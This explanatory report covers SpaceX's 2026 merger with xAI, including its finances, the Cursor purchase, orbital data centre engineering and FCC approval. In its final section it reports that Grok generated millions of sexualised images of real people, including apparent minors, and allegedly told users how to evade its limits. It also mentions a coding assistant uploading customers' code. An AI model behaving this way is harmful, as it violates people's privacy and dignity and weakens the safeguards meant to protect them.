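However, the AI unit kept its newest computers. Musk said in May that training had already moved to Colossus II. The unit's total capacity grew from 1.0 gigawatts at the end of March to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, mostly through construction there. Google has rented computers to rival AI developers, including Anthropic, for years while still developing its own models. Renting out an older site while training on a newer one is a reasonable way to earn money from equipment that loses value quickly.

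The leases help Grok's competitors. Anthropic can use Colossus to serve customers who might otherwise have chosen Grok. SpaceX presumably expects that Anthropic would have found the capacity elsewhere, in which case refusing would have cost SpaceX the rent without holding Anthropic back for long.

### Paying for the data centres

The segment's income now roughly covers its operating costs but not its expansion, and the gap is likely to widen. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told analysts on 20 October that SpaceX as a whole would spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter, up from $19.6 billion in the third. The AI segment accounted for 84% of the third-quarter total. If that share holds, the segment will have spent about $70 billion in 2026, more than five times as much as in 2025.

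Starlink was SpaceX's only profitable segment in August, when The Next Web called it "the cash machine funding everything else", but it earns far too little to fund the data centres. Its operating income was about a tenth of the AI segment's capital spending in the second quarter and about a seventh in the third, so most of the money has to come from investors and lenders.

The largest source of funds is the June share sale, which raised $85.7 billion after costs because SpaceX sold about 83 million more shares than the 555.6 million in its prospectus. At the end of June the company had $100 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly. On Johnsen's forecast, capital spending in the second half of the year would equal more than half of that, although SpaceX can also draw on income from customers.

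Before the third-quarter results, analysts forecast on average that SpaceX's capital spending would rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and that its debt would reach $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reported. The 2026 forecast was already too low, since Johnsen's guidance implied $83 billion to $88 billion for the year.

SpaceX's shares fell by more than 8% in late trading on the day of its second-quarter results, even though its revenue was higher and its loss smaller than analysts expected. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) attributed the fall to capital spending, which was billions of dollars above forecasts.

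Whether the spending pays off depends on demand for computing power several years from now. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry. EconoTimes noted that SpaceX's filing did not show how much of the segment's revenue came from such customers. The rent from Anthropic and Google comes from inside the industry, and it depends on those companies finding enough paying users of their own. If they don't, SpaceX could lose its tenants just as spare computing power becomes cheap.

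The research firm Gartner also forecasts a large shortfall, EconoTimes reported. It estimates that data centre owners will need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. The forecast depends on many guesses about prices and usage, and AI revenue has grown very quickly. But SpaceX could get into trouble even without an industry-wide collapse, because its AI segment's capital spending in nine months was nearly three times the $14.1 billion in sales that customers had firmly committed to by June.

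Musk is much more optimistic, predicting that SpaceX's annual revenue will reach $1 trillion by 2030. That would be about seventeen times the annualized revenue of $58 billion from the third quarter of 2026, which was by far the company's best quarter of the year.

### The people in charge

None of the 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk still works there, and most had left by the end of March 2026. SpaceX brought in Michael Nicolls from Starlink to lead the AI unit under Musk.

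Nicolls is a good fit for the unit's new source of income, renting out data centres. Starlink is good at building complicated hardware quickly and in large numbers, and data centres require the same skill. It is less clear that someone from Starlink can replace researchers who knew how to train large models, but Nicolls doesn't have to do this work himself if he can hire people who know how.

The accounts contain little information about how well the rebuilding has gone. The AI segment recorded $190 million of restructuring charges in the second quarter of 2025 and almost none in the first half of 2026, so the recent changes do not seem to have involved large payments to departing staff. This may be partly because founders who resign need no severance pay.

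Research spending was $2.18 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. SpaceX attributes most of the increase to computing infrastructure, so the increase is not evidence that the unit had replaced the researchers it lost. The cost of staff shares more than doubled over the year, from $247 million to $516 million. SpaceX may have been paying people more to stay, hiring more of them, or giving out shares that had become more valuable.

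The unit released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, so the departures did not stop it from finishing a major model. This is weak evidence about the longer term, because work on a model that size starts many months before release and the founders may have contributed to it. The next few versions will be a better test of the new team.

### The purchase of Cursor

In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. The price was nearly a quarter of the value the February merger had given all of xAI, including X and Colossus.

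SpaceX said it wanted Cursor to help it sell more AI to businesses. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI models, and many of them already worked in Cursor every day, whereas Grok's audience came mostly through X. Cursor also helped to build Grok 4.5. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that SpaceX trained the model "alongside Cursor" and that Cursor was offering it to users before the deal closed. A code editor shows which suggestions programmers accept, reject or correct, and an AI developer can learn a lot from this information if users allow it.

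SpaceX has to record the $60 billion price of Cursor on its balance sheet, unlike the price of xAI, because SpaceX and Cursor were not under common control. A software company owns few buildings or machines, so much of that amount will probably appear as goodwill. SpaceX had $11.6 billion of goodwill at the end of June, before the purchase. If Cursor loses its users, SpaceX may have to report a large impairment.

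The capital spending figures also exclude the $60 billion, because they cover equipment and buildings, and companies report acquisitions separately. The AI segment's total investment in 2026 is therefore well above $40 billion for the first nine months, whether SpaceX paid in cash or in shares.

At the start of December, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The AI unit was already using that name for its own coding assistant, which had uploaded customers' code in the summer. Articles about Grok Build from July 2026 therefore refer to that assistant, not the renamed editor, and the incident did not involve Cursor users.

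### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor, and its return

Cursor lets programmers choose models from several developers, and OpenAI had supplied some of them for nearly four years. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI's models would be removed from Cursor on 12 November, and Cursor would get no new ones before then, including the forthcoming Astra.

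OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave the reason as a lack of confidence that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited two earlier cases:

- Twitter broke the terms of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it.
- Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

The second case involved distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. This often costs much less than teaching a model the same skills from scratch, and AI companies commonly forbid it. Cursor would have made distillation easier because whenever a programmer used an OpenAI model in the editor, the answer passed through software that now belonged to the maker of Grok.

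OpenAI's evidence about xAI is strong because it rests on Musk's own testimony. The evidence about Twitter is OpenAI's account of a dispute to which it was a party. Neither case involved wrongdoing by Cursor's staff, whom OpenAI praised, but after August SpaceX could decide what those staff did with OpenAI's answers.

A change-of-control clause let OpenAI cancel the contract within a limited time if Cursor got a new owner. Unlike X and xAI in February, Cursor was not already under Musk's control when SpaceX bought it, so the purchase clearly changed who controlled it.

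OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and had been fighting Musk in court until his lawsuit failed in May. Taking its models out of Cursor would have weakened a competitor's new purchase. However, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and programmers could still have used its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the renamed editor, which now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement adds stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, which might mean a way of preventing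 or detecting distillation.

The reversal makes it less likely that OpenAI mainly wanted to damage Cursor, since it could have let the contract end. OpenAI seems to have used its right to cancel to get better terms. SpaceX gained too, because the editor would have been harder to sell without OpenAI's newest models.

### How Grok compares with its competitors

When SpaceX reported its second-quarter results, it called Grok 4.5 its "largest and smartest model yet", which compares it only with earlier versions of Grok. SpaceX also said that Grok 4.5 was based on a foundation model with 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models tend to be more capable if they have enough good training data, but a parameter count does not directly measure capability.

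SpaceX's effort to keep OpenAI's models in its editor suggests that it did not expect Grok alone to satisfy programmers. This does not prove that Grok is worse at coding, because different models suit different tasks and people like to be able to switch. An editor with several models would be more attractive even if Grok were the best of them.

Revenue is a better measure of Grok's commercial position. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's "AI solutions and infrastructure" category brought in about $600 million, excluding the new computing contracts but including subscriptions to both X and Grok. Anthropic pays more than six times that amount per quarter to rent a single SpaceX data centre. A competitor therefore expects to earn enough from its own models to pay SpaceX far more for computers than SpaceX's customers were paying for Grok.

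## Why SpaceX and xAI were combined

Musk said he was combining SpaceX and xAI to put data centres in orbit, where satellites could run AI chips on solar power. Critics offered a simpler explanation, that xAI needed money and SpaceX could raise it. Both may be true, but even if orbital data centres are a good idea, that doesn't by itself justify a rocket company owning an AI lab.

### Musk's argument

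Musk argued for the merger in a memo that SpaceX posted on its website the same day. He wrote that Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity "even in the near term, without imposing hardship on communities and the environment", according to Advanced Television's *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*. He also claimed that in the long term, "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026).

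The argument has five premises:

1. AI will need more electricity than Earth can supply in time.
2. Sunlight in orbit is a cheaper source of power.
3. Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, will make launches cheap enough.
4. Engineers can cope with heat, radiation and the difficulty of repairs.
5. One company should own both the rockets and the AI lab.

### Electricity on Earth

American data centres drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2023 and may draw between 37 and 66 gigawatts by 2028, according to projections cited in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. That is an increase of roughly 3 to 9 gigawatts a year. Turyshev finds that the usual obstacle is delay in getting grid connections, power lines and equipment, rather than a shortage of energy over the year.

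In its S-1, SpaceX supports the first premise by noting that US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023. This is weak evidence, because demand was also nearly flat and utilities had little reason to build. SpaceX adds that generation in China has recently grown about twice as fast as in the United States, which suggests that a country can build faster if it wants to.

SpaceX's own record also counts against the premise. Its AI unit brought the first cluster of Colossus II online in 91 days, relying heavily on gas turbines. But not every developer can do this, and local opposition to data centres is growing over electricity, water and utility bills. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that Earth can supply the power, but often slowly and despite local opposition.

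Musk's plans go far beyond the forecasts. He wants to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year and thinks ten times that is possible, according to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the fastest growth that Turyshev cites for all American data centres. No grid could expand that fast, but it's far from clear that customers would want so much computing.

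### One megawatt in orbit

Sunlight in space near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar cells that convert 30% of it produce about 408 watts per square metre, so a satellite with one megawatt of chips needs about 2,450 square metres of panel.

SpaceX estimates that a solar panel in orbit yields more than five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground, where the air dims sunlight and panels are in the dark half the time. A satellite can stay in sunlight by flying along the line between day and night, in a dawn-dusk orbit. SpaceX also applied for orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites would typically spend more than a third of their time in Earth's shadow. By Turyshev's formula, these satellites would need about two thirds more panel area, as well as batteries.

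Free sunlight in orbit saves less money than it may seem. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of chips on Earth uses about $700,000 of electricity a year, or $3.5 million over five years. Orbit is cheaper only if building and launching the satellite adds less than SpaceX saves on electricity, buildings, cooling and grid connections.

The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, writes that they need no cooling water because space is so cold. They indeed need no water, but the cold is less helpful than it sounds. A vacuum insulates, as in a thermos flask, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The amount depends on the radiator's temperature:

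heat shed per square metre of surface = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat, on a scale from 0 to 1. A surface at 300 kelvin (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds 413 watts per square metre. A flat radiator has two faces, so it sheds about 830 watts per square metre, and shedding one megawatt requires about 1,200 square metres. This ignores heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun and Earth.

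Turyshev's worked example includes that heat and several other losses.

| For one megawatt of chips | Simple calculation | Turyshev's main case |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, including pumps and other equipment | 1 MW | 1.25 MW |
| Solar panel | 2,450 m² | 5,640 m² |
| Radiator temperature | 27°C | 77°C |
| Radiating surface | 2,400 m² (both faces) | 2,500 m² |
| Mass of panels and radiators | Not calculated | 29 tonnes |
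| Total mass, without the AI chips' purchase cost | Not calculated | 34 to 59 tonnes |

His panel is more than twice as large because he allows for ageing cells, gaps between them and losses in the wiring. His radiator needs about the same area as the simple one because its higher temperature offsets the extra heat. Raising a radiator's temperature from 350 to 400 kelvin cuts its area by about 40%, but the chips must be even hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it, which makes them fail sooner.

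None of this rules out an orbital data centre. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips would need a tenth of Turyshev's areas, or about 560 square metres of panel, which a strip 75 metres long and 7.5 metres wide would provide. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that US regulators have approved satellites measuring 70 to 75 metres.

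### Mass and launch cost

The comparison with Earth depends on the satellite's mass per kilowatt and the cost per kilogram of building and launching it. Turyshev estimates that the buildings, power and cooling for a data centre on Earth cost $10 million to $40 million per megawatt. He leaves out the chips, which both kinds of data centre need.

At his mid-range figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre can match that cost only if SpaceX builds and launches it for $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch is about $3,360 per kilogram, excluding the cost of building the satellite.

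SpaceX wants to fit more than 100 kilowatts of computing into each tonne (less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt). With Starship, it aims to cut launch costs by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less.

| Mass of one megawatt | Launch at Falcon 9's price | Launch at Starship's target cost | Break-even for building and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes (Turyshev) | $134 million | $7.4 million | $250 to $1,000 per kg |
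| 10 tonnes (SpaceX's target) | $34 million | $1.9 million | $1,000 to $4,000 per kg |

SpaceX's case depends on light satellites as much as on cheap rockets. If SpaceX met both targets, launch would be a minor expense. If it met only the target for mass, launching at Falcon 9's price would still fall within the range of costs on Earth, but near the top, leaving little for building the satellite.

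The mass target looks very hard to meet with conventional designs. With the lightest panels, the lightest radiators and the hottest radiator temperature in Turyshev's ranges for existing and expected technology, and his other assumptions unchanged, the panels and radiators come to about 13 kilograms per kilowatt. That exceeds SpaceX's entire target before adding a frame, engines, shielding or the computers.

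*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a different design that might do better. It spreads the chips in a thin layer between the solar cells and a sheet that serves as both support and radiator, which would remove the separate panel structure and most of the wiring. The chips would add no heat overall, because the solar energy a panel absorbs ends up as heat whether or not it powers a chip first. A flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates equally well from both sides settles at about 58°C, ignoring heat from Earth. SpaceX has not said that it will build satellites this way.

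The launch target is more plausible but still unproven. Falcon 9's list price includes SpaceX's profit, whereas SpaceX would pay only its own costs, and the company has a good record of making rockets cheaper. However, SpaceX acknowledges in the S-1 that AI satellites at scale make economic sense only if Starship becomes fully reusable. Even then, a launch cost of $185 per kilogram leaves $65 per kilogram for construction at the low end of Turyshev's break-even range. For comparison, a 1.5-tonne car that sells for $30,000 costs $20 per kilogram, without the engineering needed to withstand a rocket launch.

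SpaceX calculates that 100 gigawatts a year would require about a million tonnes of satellites, roughly 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025. The current Starship should carry 100 tonnes, so this would take 10,000 flights a year, or more than one an hour. SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025. It is designing later versions of Starship to carry twice as much, which would halve the number of flights.

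### Radiation, repairs and data links

Radiation gradually damages chips and also flips individual bits. Turyshev estimates that chips behind a few millimetres of aluminium would receive about 5 kilorads over five years in a 600-kilometre dawn-dusk orbit, and 12 to 20 kilorads at 1,200 kilometres. Software can recover from many bit flips by saving its work regularly and returning to the last good copy, though this uses some computing time. SpaceX has relevant experience: it has about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, and the broadband models average 99.9% uptime. But a Starlink satellite carries much less computing power than an AI satellite would.

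In the S-1's sales pitch, SpaceX says it has "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI satellites, but in the risk factors it warns that nobody has operated AI computing in orbit and that such equipment is untested in the conditions there. The warning seems slightly too strong, since *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* mentions small-scale tests, though nobody has tested anything close to what SpaceX plans.

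Musk promised "little operating or maintenance costs" in his memo, which is true only in that nobody will visit the satellites to fix them. SpaceX plans to test chips on the ground to find those that fail early, and to move work to other satellites when a chip fails in orbit. It would then have to launch replacements, and it expects satellites to wear out sooner than the computers inside them.

Turyshev calculates that if a satellite is meant to last five years and has a 10% annual risk of permanent failure, each unit of computing it delivers costs about 27% more than if it could not fail. With a 20% annual risk, it costs 58% more. If chips on Earth also improve by 20% a year, the extra cost at the 10% risk rises to 93%. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that better maintenance could reduce these losses but cannot shrink the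 radiators or increase the capacity of the links to the ground.

Those links limit what the satellites can do. Turyshev considers interactive services a poor fit for orbit because they need fast replies and may move a lot of data. He thinks long calculations that can wait, such as simulations, would suit it better. SpaceX, however, mainly intends to use the satellites for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

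SpaceX probably has the better argument for text. Suppose an answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and 5 kilobytes of data, or about 17 megabytes per kilowatt-hour. In one of Turyshev's examples, a one-megawatt satellite at half load can transmit about 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, about 500 times as much. Video would need far more data. Training a large model would also be difficult, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data and a 100-kilowatt satellite could power fewer than a hundred of today's most powerful ones.

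Moving chips into orbit gets around a shortage of electricity, but SpaceX would still need enough chips. It says in its S-1 that orbital AI at scale requires "significantly more than are currently available to us", and that it has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. SpaceX plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel through a project called Terafab, but neither partner is obliged to stay.

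### The application for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026, the day before the date on the merger agreement, a SpaceX subsidiary asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million satellites. The FCC licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use. Its *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites orbiting 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, linked by laser to one another and to Starlink, which would pass their data to the ground. If each satellite carried 100 kilowatts of chips, a million would provide 100 gigawatts, the amount Musk wants to launch every year.

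SpaceX also asked the FCC to exempt it from posting a bond and from the usual deployment deadlines, which at the time gave a company six years to launch half of its constellation and nine to finish it.

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon and Viasat compete with Starlink, so they had a commercial reason to object. In its March reply, SpaceX (2026) called their claims about radio interference baseless, arguing that the satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser and use radio only as a backup.

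The FCC approved the million satellites on 25 November 2026, but only up to about 1,000 kilometres. It also restricted the use of radio frequencies and required safeguards against interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX got deadlines, though easier ones than usual:

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Average pace if SpaceX only just meets each deadline |
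|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, and Smith both report that one satellite is enough to meet the 2033 deadline, so SpaceX could keep its licence for seven years without showing that the plan works at scale.

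SpaceX must also produce another debris plan for four of the six permitted altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). These bands lie above 600 kilometres, where the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay up for decades. Starlink satellites already make more than 1,000 automated manoeuvres a day to avoid collisions. If manoeuvres rose only in proportion to the number of satellites, a million satellites would make about 100,000 a day.

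Smith reports that the astronomers were "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision because they expect the satellites to spoil ground-based observations. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, had asked for a review of the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC ruled that astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Its approval therefore lets SpaceX use certain frequencies and orbits, but does not establish whether the constellation is harmless or practical.

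### Progress since the merger

SpaceX's S-1 gave 2028 as the earliest date for launching AI satellites. In June SpaceX named the constellation Starmind (Wall, 2026, *Another 'Star' is born*). By August it planned to begin launches in early 2027, and Musk was promising 10 gigawatts in orbit by the end of that year, according to *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Васин, 2026). *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) also gave 2027 as a possible date for the first orbital computing.

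A first satellite in 2027 is plausible, but 10 gigawatts is not. Even at SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, 10 gigawatts would require 100,000 tonnes of satellites, or 1,000 full Starship flights. It would also be seven times the computing capacity the AI unit had on the ground in June 2026.

According to Kennedy (2026) in the fan blog post *Is Starmind Realistic?*, Starship reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink satellites, and in mid-November the launch tower caught the upper stage after an orbital flight. SpaceX kept to the schedule in its S-1, which said it expected Starship to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. Catching the upper stage is a necessary step towards full reuse, but cheap launches require SpaceX to refly the same vehicle quickly and many times, which is harder.

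### Whether one company has to own both

If Musk is right about electricity, sunlight, launch costs and engineering, SpaceX would have good reason to build orbital data centres, but it could rent them to xAI without owning the company. Anthropic and Google already rent computing power from SpaceX while competing with Grok.

SpaceX also works with separate companies on other parts of the plan. It is developing Terafab with Tesla and Intel under agreements that leave all three independent, although the satellites need chips as much as they need rockets. Google has published a study of orbital computing, though it does not own a rocket company. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres.

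The best argument for owning an AI lab instead of contracting with one is that a contract may be too easy to end for such a large project. After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on satellites needs customers who will stay for years, and an AI lab that it owns cannot leave for a cheaper supplier. Starlink is an encouraging precedent because it gave SpaceX's rocket business a large, reliable customer. SpaceX also expects to benefit from deciding which work to run on Earth and which in orbit.

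This is a reasonable argument for a close partnership, but long contracts with penalties for leaving could achieve much the same thing. Owning the customer also doesn't remove the risk, because if Grok fails to attract enough users, SpaceX will have idle satellites and a struggling AI lab.

The AI unit's experience of running Colossus would help SpaceX run data centres in orbit, but SpaceX could have hired people with that experience or bought the data centres alone. The social network X, which came with the deal, has a less obvious use in the project. The fifth premise therefore holds only in a weak form, because common ownership may make the project easier to coordinate but is not required.

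### The financial explanation

The news article *Elon Musk is merging SpaceX and xAI to build data centers* gives a simpler reason for the merger: SpaceX was profitable, while xAI was losing money and spending its cash quickly. xAI also had about $17.5 billion of expensive debt.

But SpaceX's existing businesses could not have funded the AI segment for long. In 2025 the rocket and Starlink businesses earned $7.8 billion in adjusted EBITDA and spent slightly more than that on equipment and buildings. The AI segment needed about $14 billion from outside the segment to cover its running losses and capital spending.

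SpaceX's ability to raise money was more useful. Within five months of the merger, SpaceX had replaced the old debt with cheaper loans and raised $85.7 billion from public investors. Anyone who wanted to invest in Starlink now also had to help fund Grok's data centres.

SpaceX may have benefited from the merger too. In the S-1, it estimated its total addressable market, meaning all the sales it could in theory compete for, at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion from AI. Such estimates tend to be generous, but without xAI, SpaceX would have had a much weaker claim to the AI market.

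The main objection to this explanation is that xAI could still raise money by itself. Investors had put in $20 billion in January, so the company was not about to collapse. But the AI segment spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings in the first half of 2026, so an independent xAI would have had to raise more money soon or build much more slowly.

The financial explanation accounts for the merger better than the orbital one. In February 2026 xAI urgently needed capital, which a merger could provide, whereas SpaceX could have pursued orbital computing through contracts. Musk may still have been sincere about data centres in space. SpaceX filed its application before it signed the merger agreement, and it has kept working on the plan since the share sale, when it no longer needed the plan to attract investors. He may have seen the merger as a way to pay for AI on the ground now and in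 orbit later.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The order of events so far is not much help. Loans take weeks to arrange and satellites take years to build, so the money would have come first whatever Musk's main reason was. Other evidence would be more informative:

| Evidence | Expected if money was the main reason | Expected if orbital computing was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
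| Internal papers from January 2026 | Forecasts of when xAI would run short of cash | Satellite plans that depended on owning xAI |
| AI capital spending from 2027 | Nearly all on the ground, as launch dates slip | A growing share on satellites |
| Users of the first large group of satellites | Mostly outside customers, if SpaceX builds it | Mostly Grok |
| Results at rival companies | Separate rocket and AI companies manage with contracts | Contracts fail, and rivals merge too |

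The internal documents would be the most direct evidence of why the companies combined, but they may never become public, since shareholders will find it hard to sue. SpaceX could help by publishing how much of its AI spending goes to satellites. Its S-1 gives only a total for the segment.

A successful Starmind launch would show that SpaceX can build a computing satellite, but it might have done that without buying xAI. The case that the two companies needed to merge would be stronger if there were evidence that Grok's engineers had shaped the design, or that SpaceX could not find outside customers willing to commit for long enough.

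## Lawsuits, regulation and safety commitments after the change of name

A company that changes its name keeps its existing obligations. In *Alley v. Miramon* (1980), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that a name change does not affect a corporation's identity, property, rights or liabilities. Section 81 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 sets the same rule and allows a lawsuit against a company under its old name to continue under the new one.

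Neither renaming gave the AI unit a defence against claims over what it did as xAI. The February merger did not remove those claims either, because it left the operating companies and their liabilities in place.

It is less clear whether SpaceX, the parent company, is also liable. A parent is normally liable only for its own conduct, a rule that the Supreme Court applied to pollution in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Under that ruling, a parent can be liable if it runs the subsidiary's plant itself.

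### Grok's sexualised images

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. In late December, X users began replying to women's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered pictures.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated. The group estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

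The sample is easily large enough to support the main figure. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. A bigger uncertainty comes from judging which pictures were sexualised and how old people looked. The total also includes people in swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images. But a separate 24-hour count in early January, using a different method, found about 6,700 suggestive or nudified images an hour. That is roughly 60% of the group's average rate, so the two counts are of the same order of magnitude.

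The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the dates span 11 days, which also fits the figure of 190 images a minute in Oregon's lawsuit.

Oregon also cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X Corp. sent to a national clearing house, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise is weaker evidence, because a company also files more reports when it looks harder. It is more damaging that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onwards initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

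On 9 January X stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who did not pay. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing. Both measures left gaps, since people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Meanwhile, three countries blocked Grok:

- Indonesia, from 10 January to 1 February
- Malaysia, from 11 to 23 January
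- the Philippines, from 16 to 21 January

The last block ended the day before SpaceX bought xAI. The investigations have lasted longer.

| Authority | Main target | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | X | Opened an investigation on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Opened an investigation on 14 January |
| European Commission | X | Announced an investigation in late January |
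| Britain's data protection regulator | X and xAI | Opened investigations on 3 February |
| Paris prosecutors | X | Searched X's offices on 3 February; Musk missed a hearing on 20 April |
| Ireland's data protection regulator | X | Opened an investigation in February |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Grok | Found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |

Most of the foreign authorities focused on X, which ran the platform where the images spread. X did not change its name in 2026, so the renaming of the AI unit makes little difference to these authorities.

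A group of 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to demand stronger safeguards, according to a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026). Two states sued ten months later.

### Who the plaintiffs are suing

The table lists some of the main lawsuits over the images.

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Named defendants | Claim or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, mother of one of Musk's children | 15 January | xAI | Redress for sexualised images of her |
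| Three teenagers from Tennessee | 16 March | xAI | Damages and an order to stop Grok making such images |
| City of Baltimore | 24 March | X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and SpaceX | Penalties, restitution and an injunction |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | 3 June | The AI unit | Misuse of private information |
| Oregon | 23 November | SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp. and SpaceX | Penalties, return of profits and an injunction |
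| Virginia | 23 November | SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence | Penalties, return of profits and an injunction |

The Oregon and Virginia cases have barely begun, but a proposed class action by women in California is further along. The federal judge there refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling does not decide whether the company is liable.

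X.AI Corp., the parent of X.AI LLC, appears to still exist under a new name. Baltimore's complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), names as defendants a corporation and an LLC, both called X.AI. Eight months later, Oregon named a corporation and an LLC, both called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The simplest explanation is that both companies changed their names. Plaintiffs can get corporate details wrong, though. Baltimore described X Corp. as a subsidiary of X.AI Corp., when both belonged to the holding company.

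SpaceX has a good argument that it should not be liable for the images from December and January, because it did not yet own xAI. Baltimore's lawyers describe SpaceX as a company that Musk founded and runs, and that announced its purchase of xAI in February. They explain why a Maryland court can hear the claims against the xAI companies and X Corp., but give no separate explanation for SpaceX.

Oregon and Virginia have a better chance against the parent company, SpaceX, because they sued more than nine months after the merger and allege that Grok can still produce such images and tells users how to get around its limits. But they have to show what SpaceX itself did. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that "SpaceX allowed Grok and the X platform" to create and share the material, though "SpaceX" here could mean the parent company or the whole group. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield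 and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), his department's announcement, calls X and Grok products of SpaceX and still refers to the subsidiaries as xAI.

The states mainly accuse the companies of deception. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product", while the companies told the public they had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Oregon also alleges that xAI did too little testing before release and did not properly filter requests and images.

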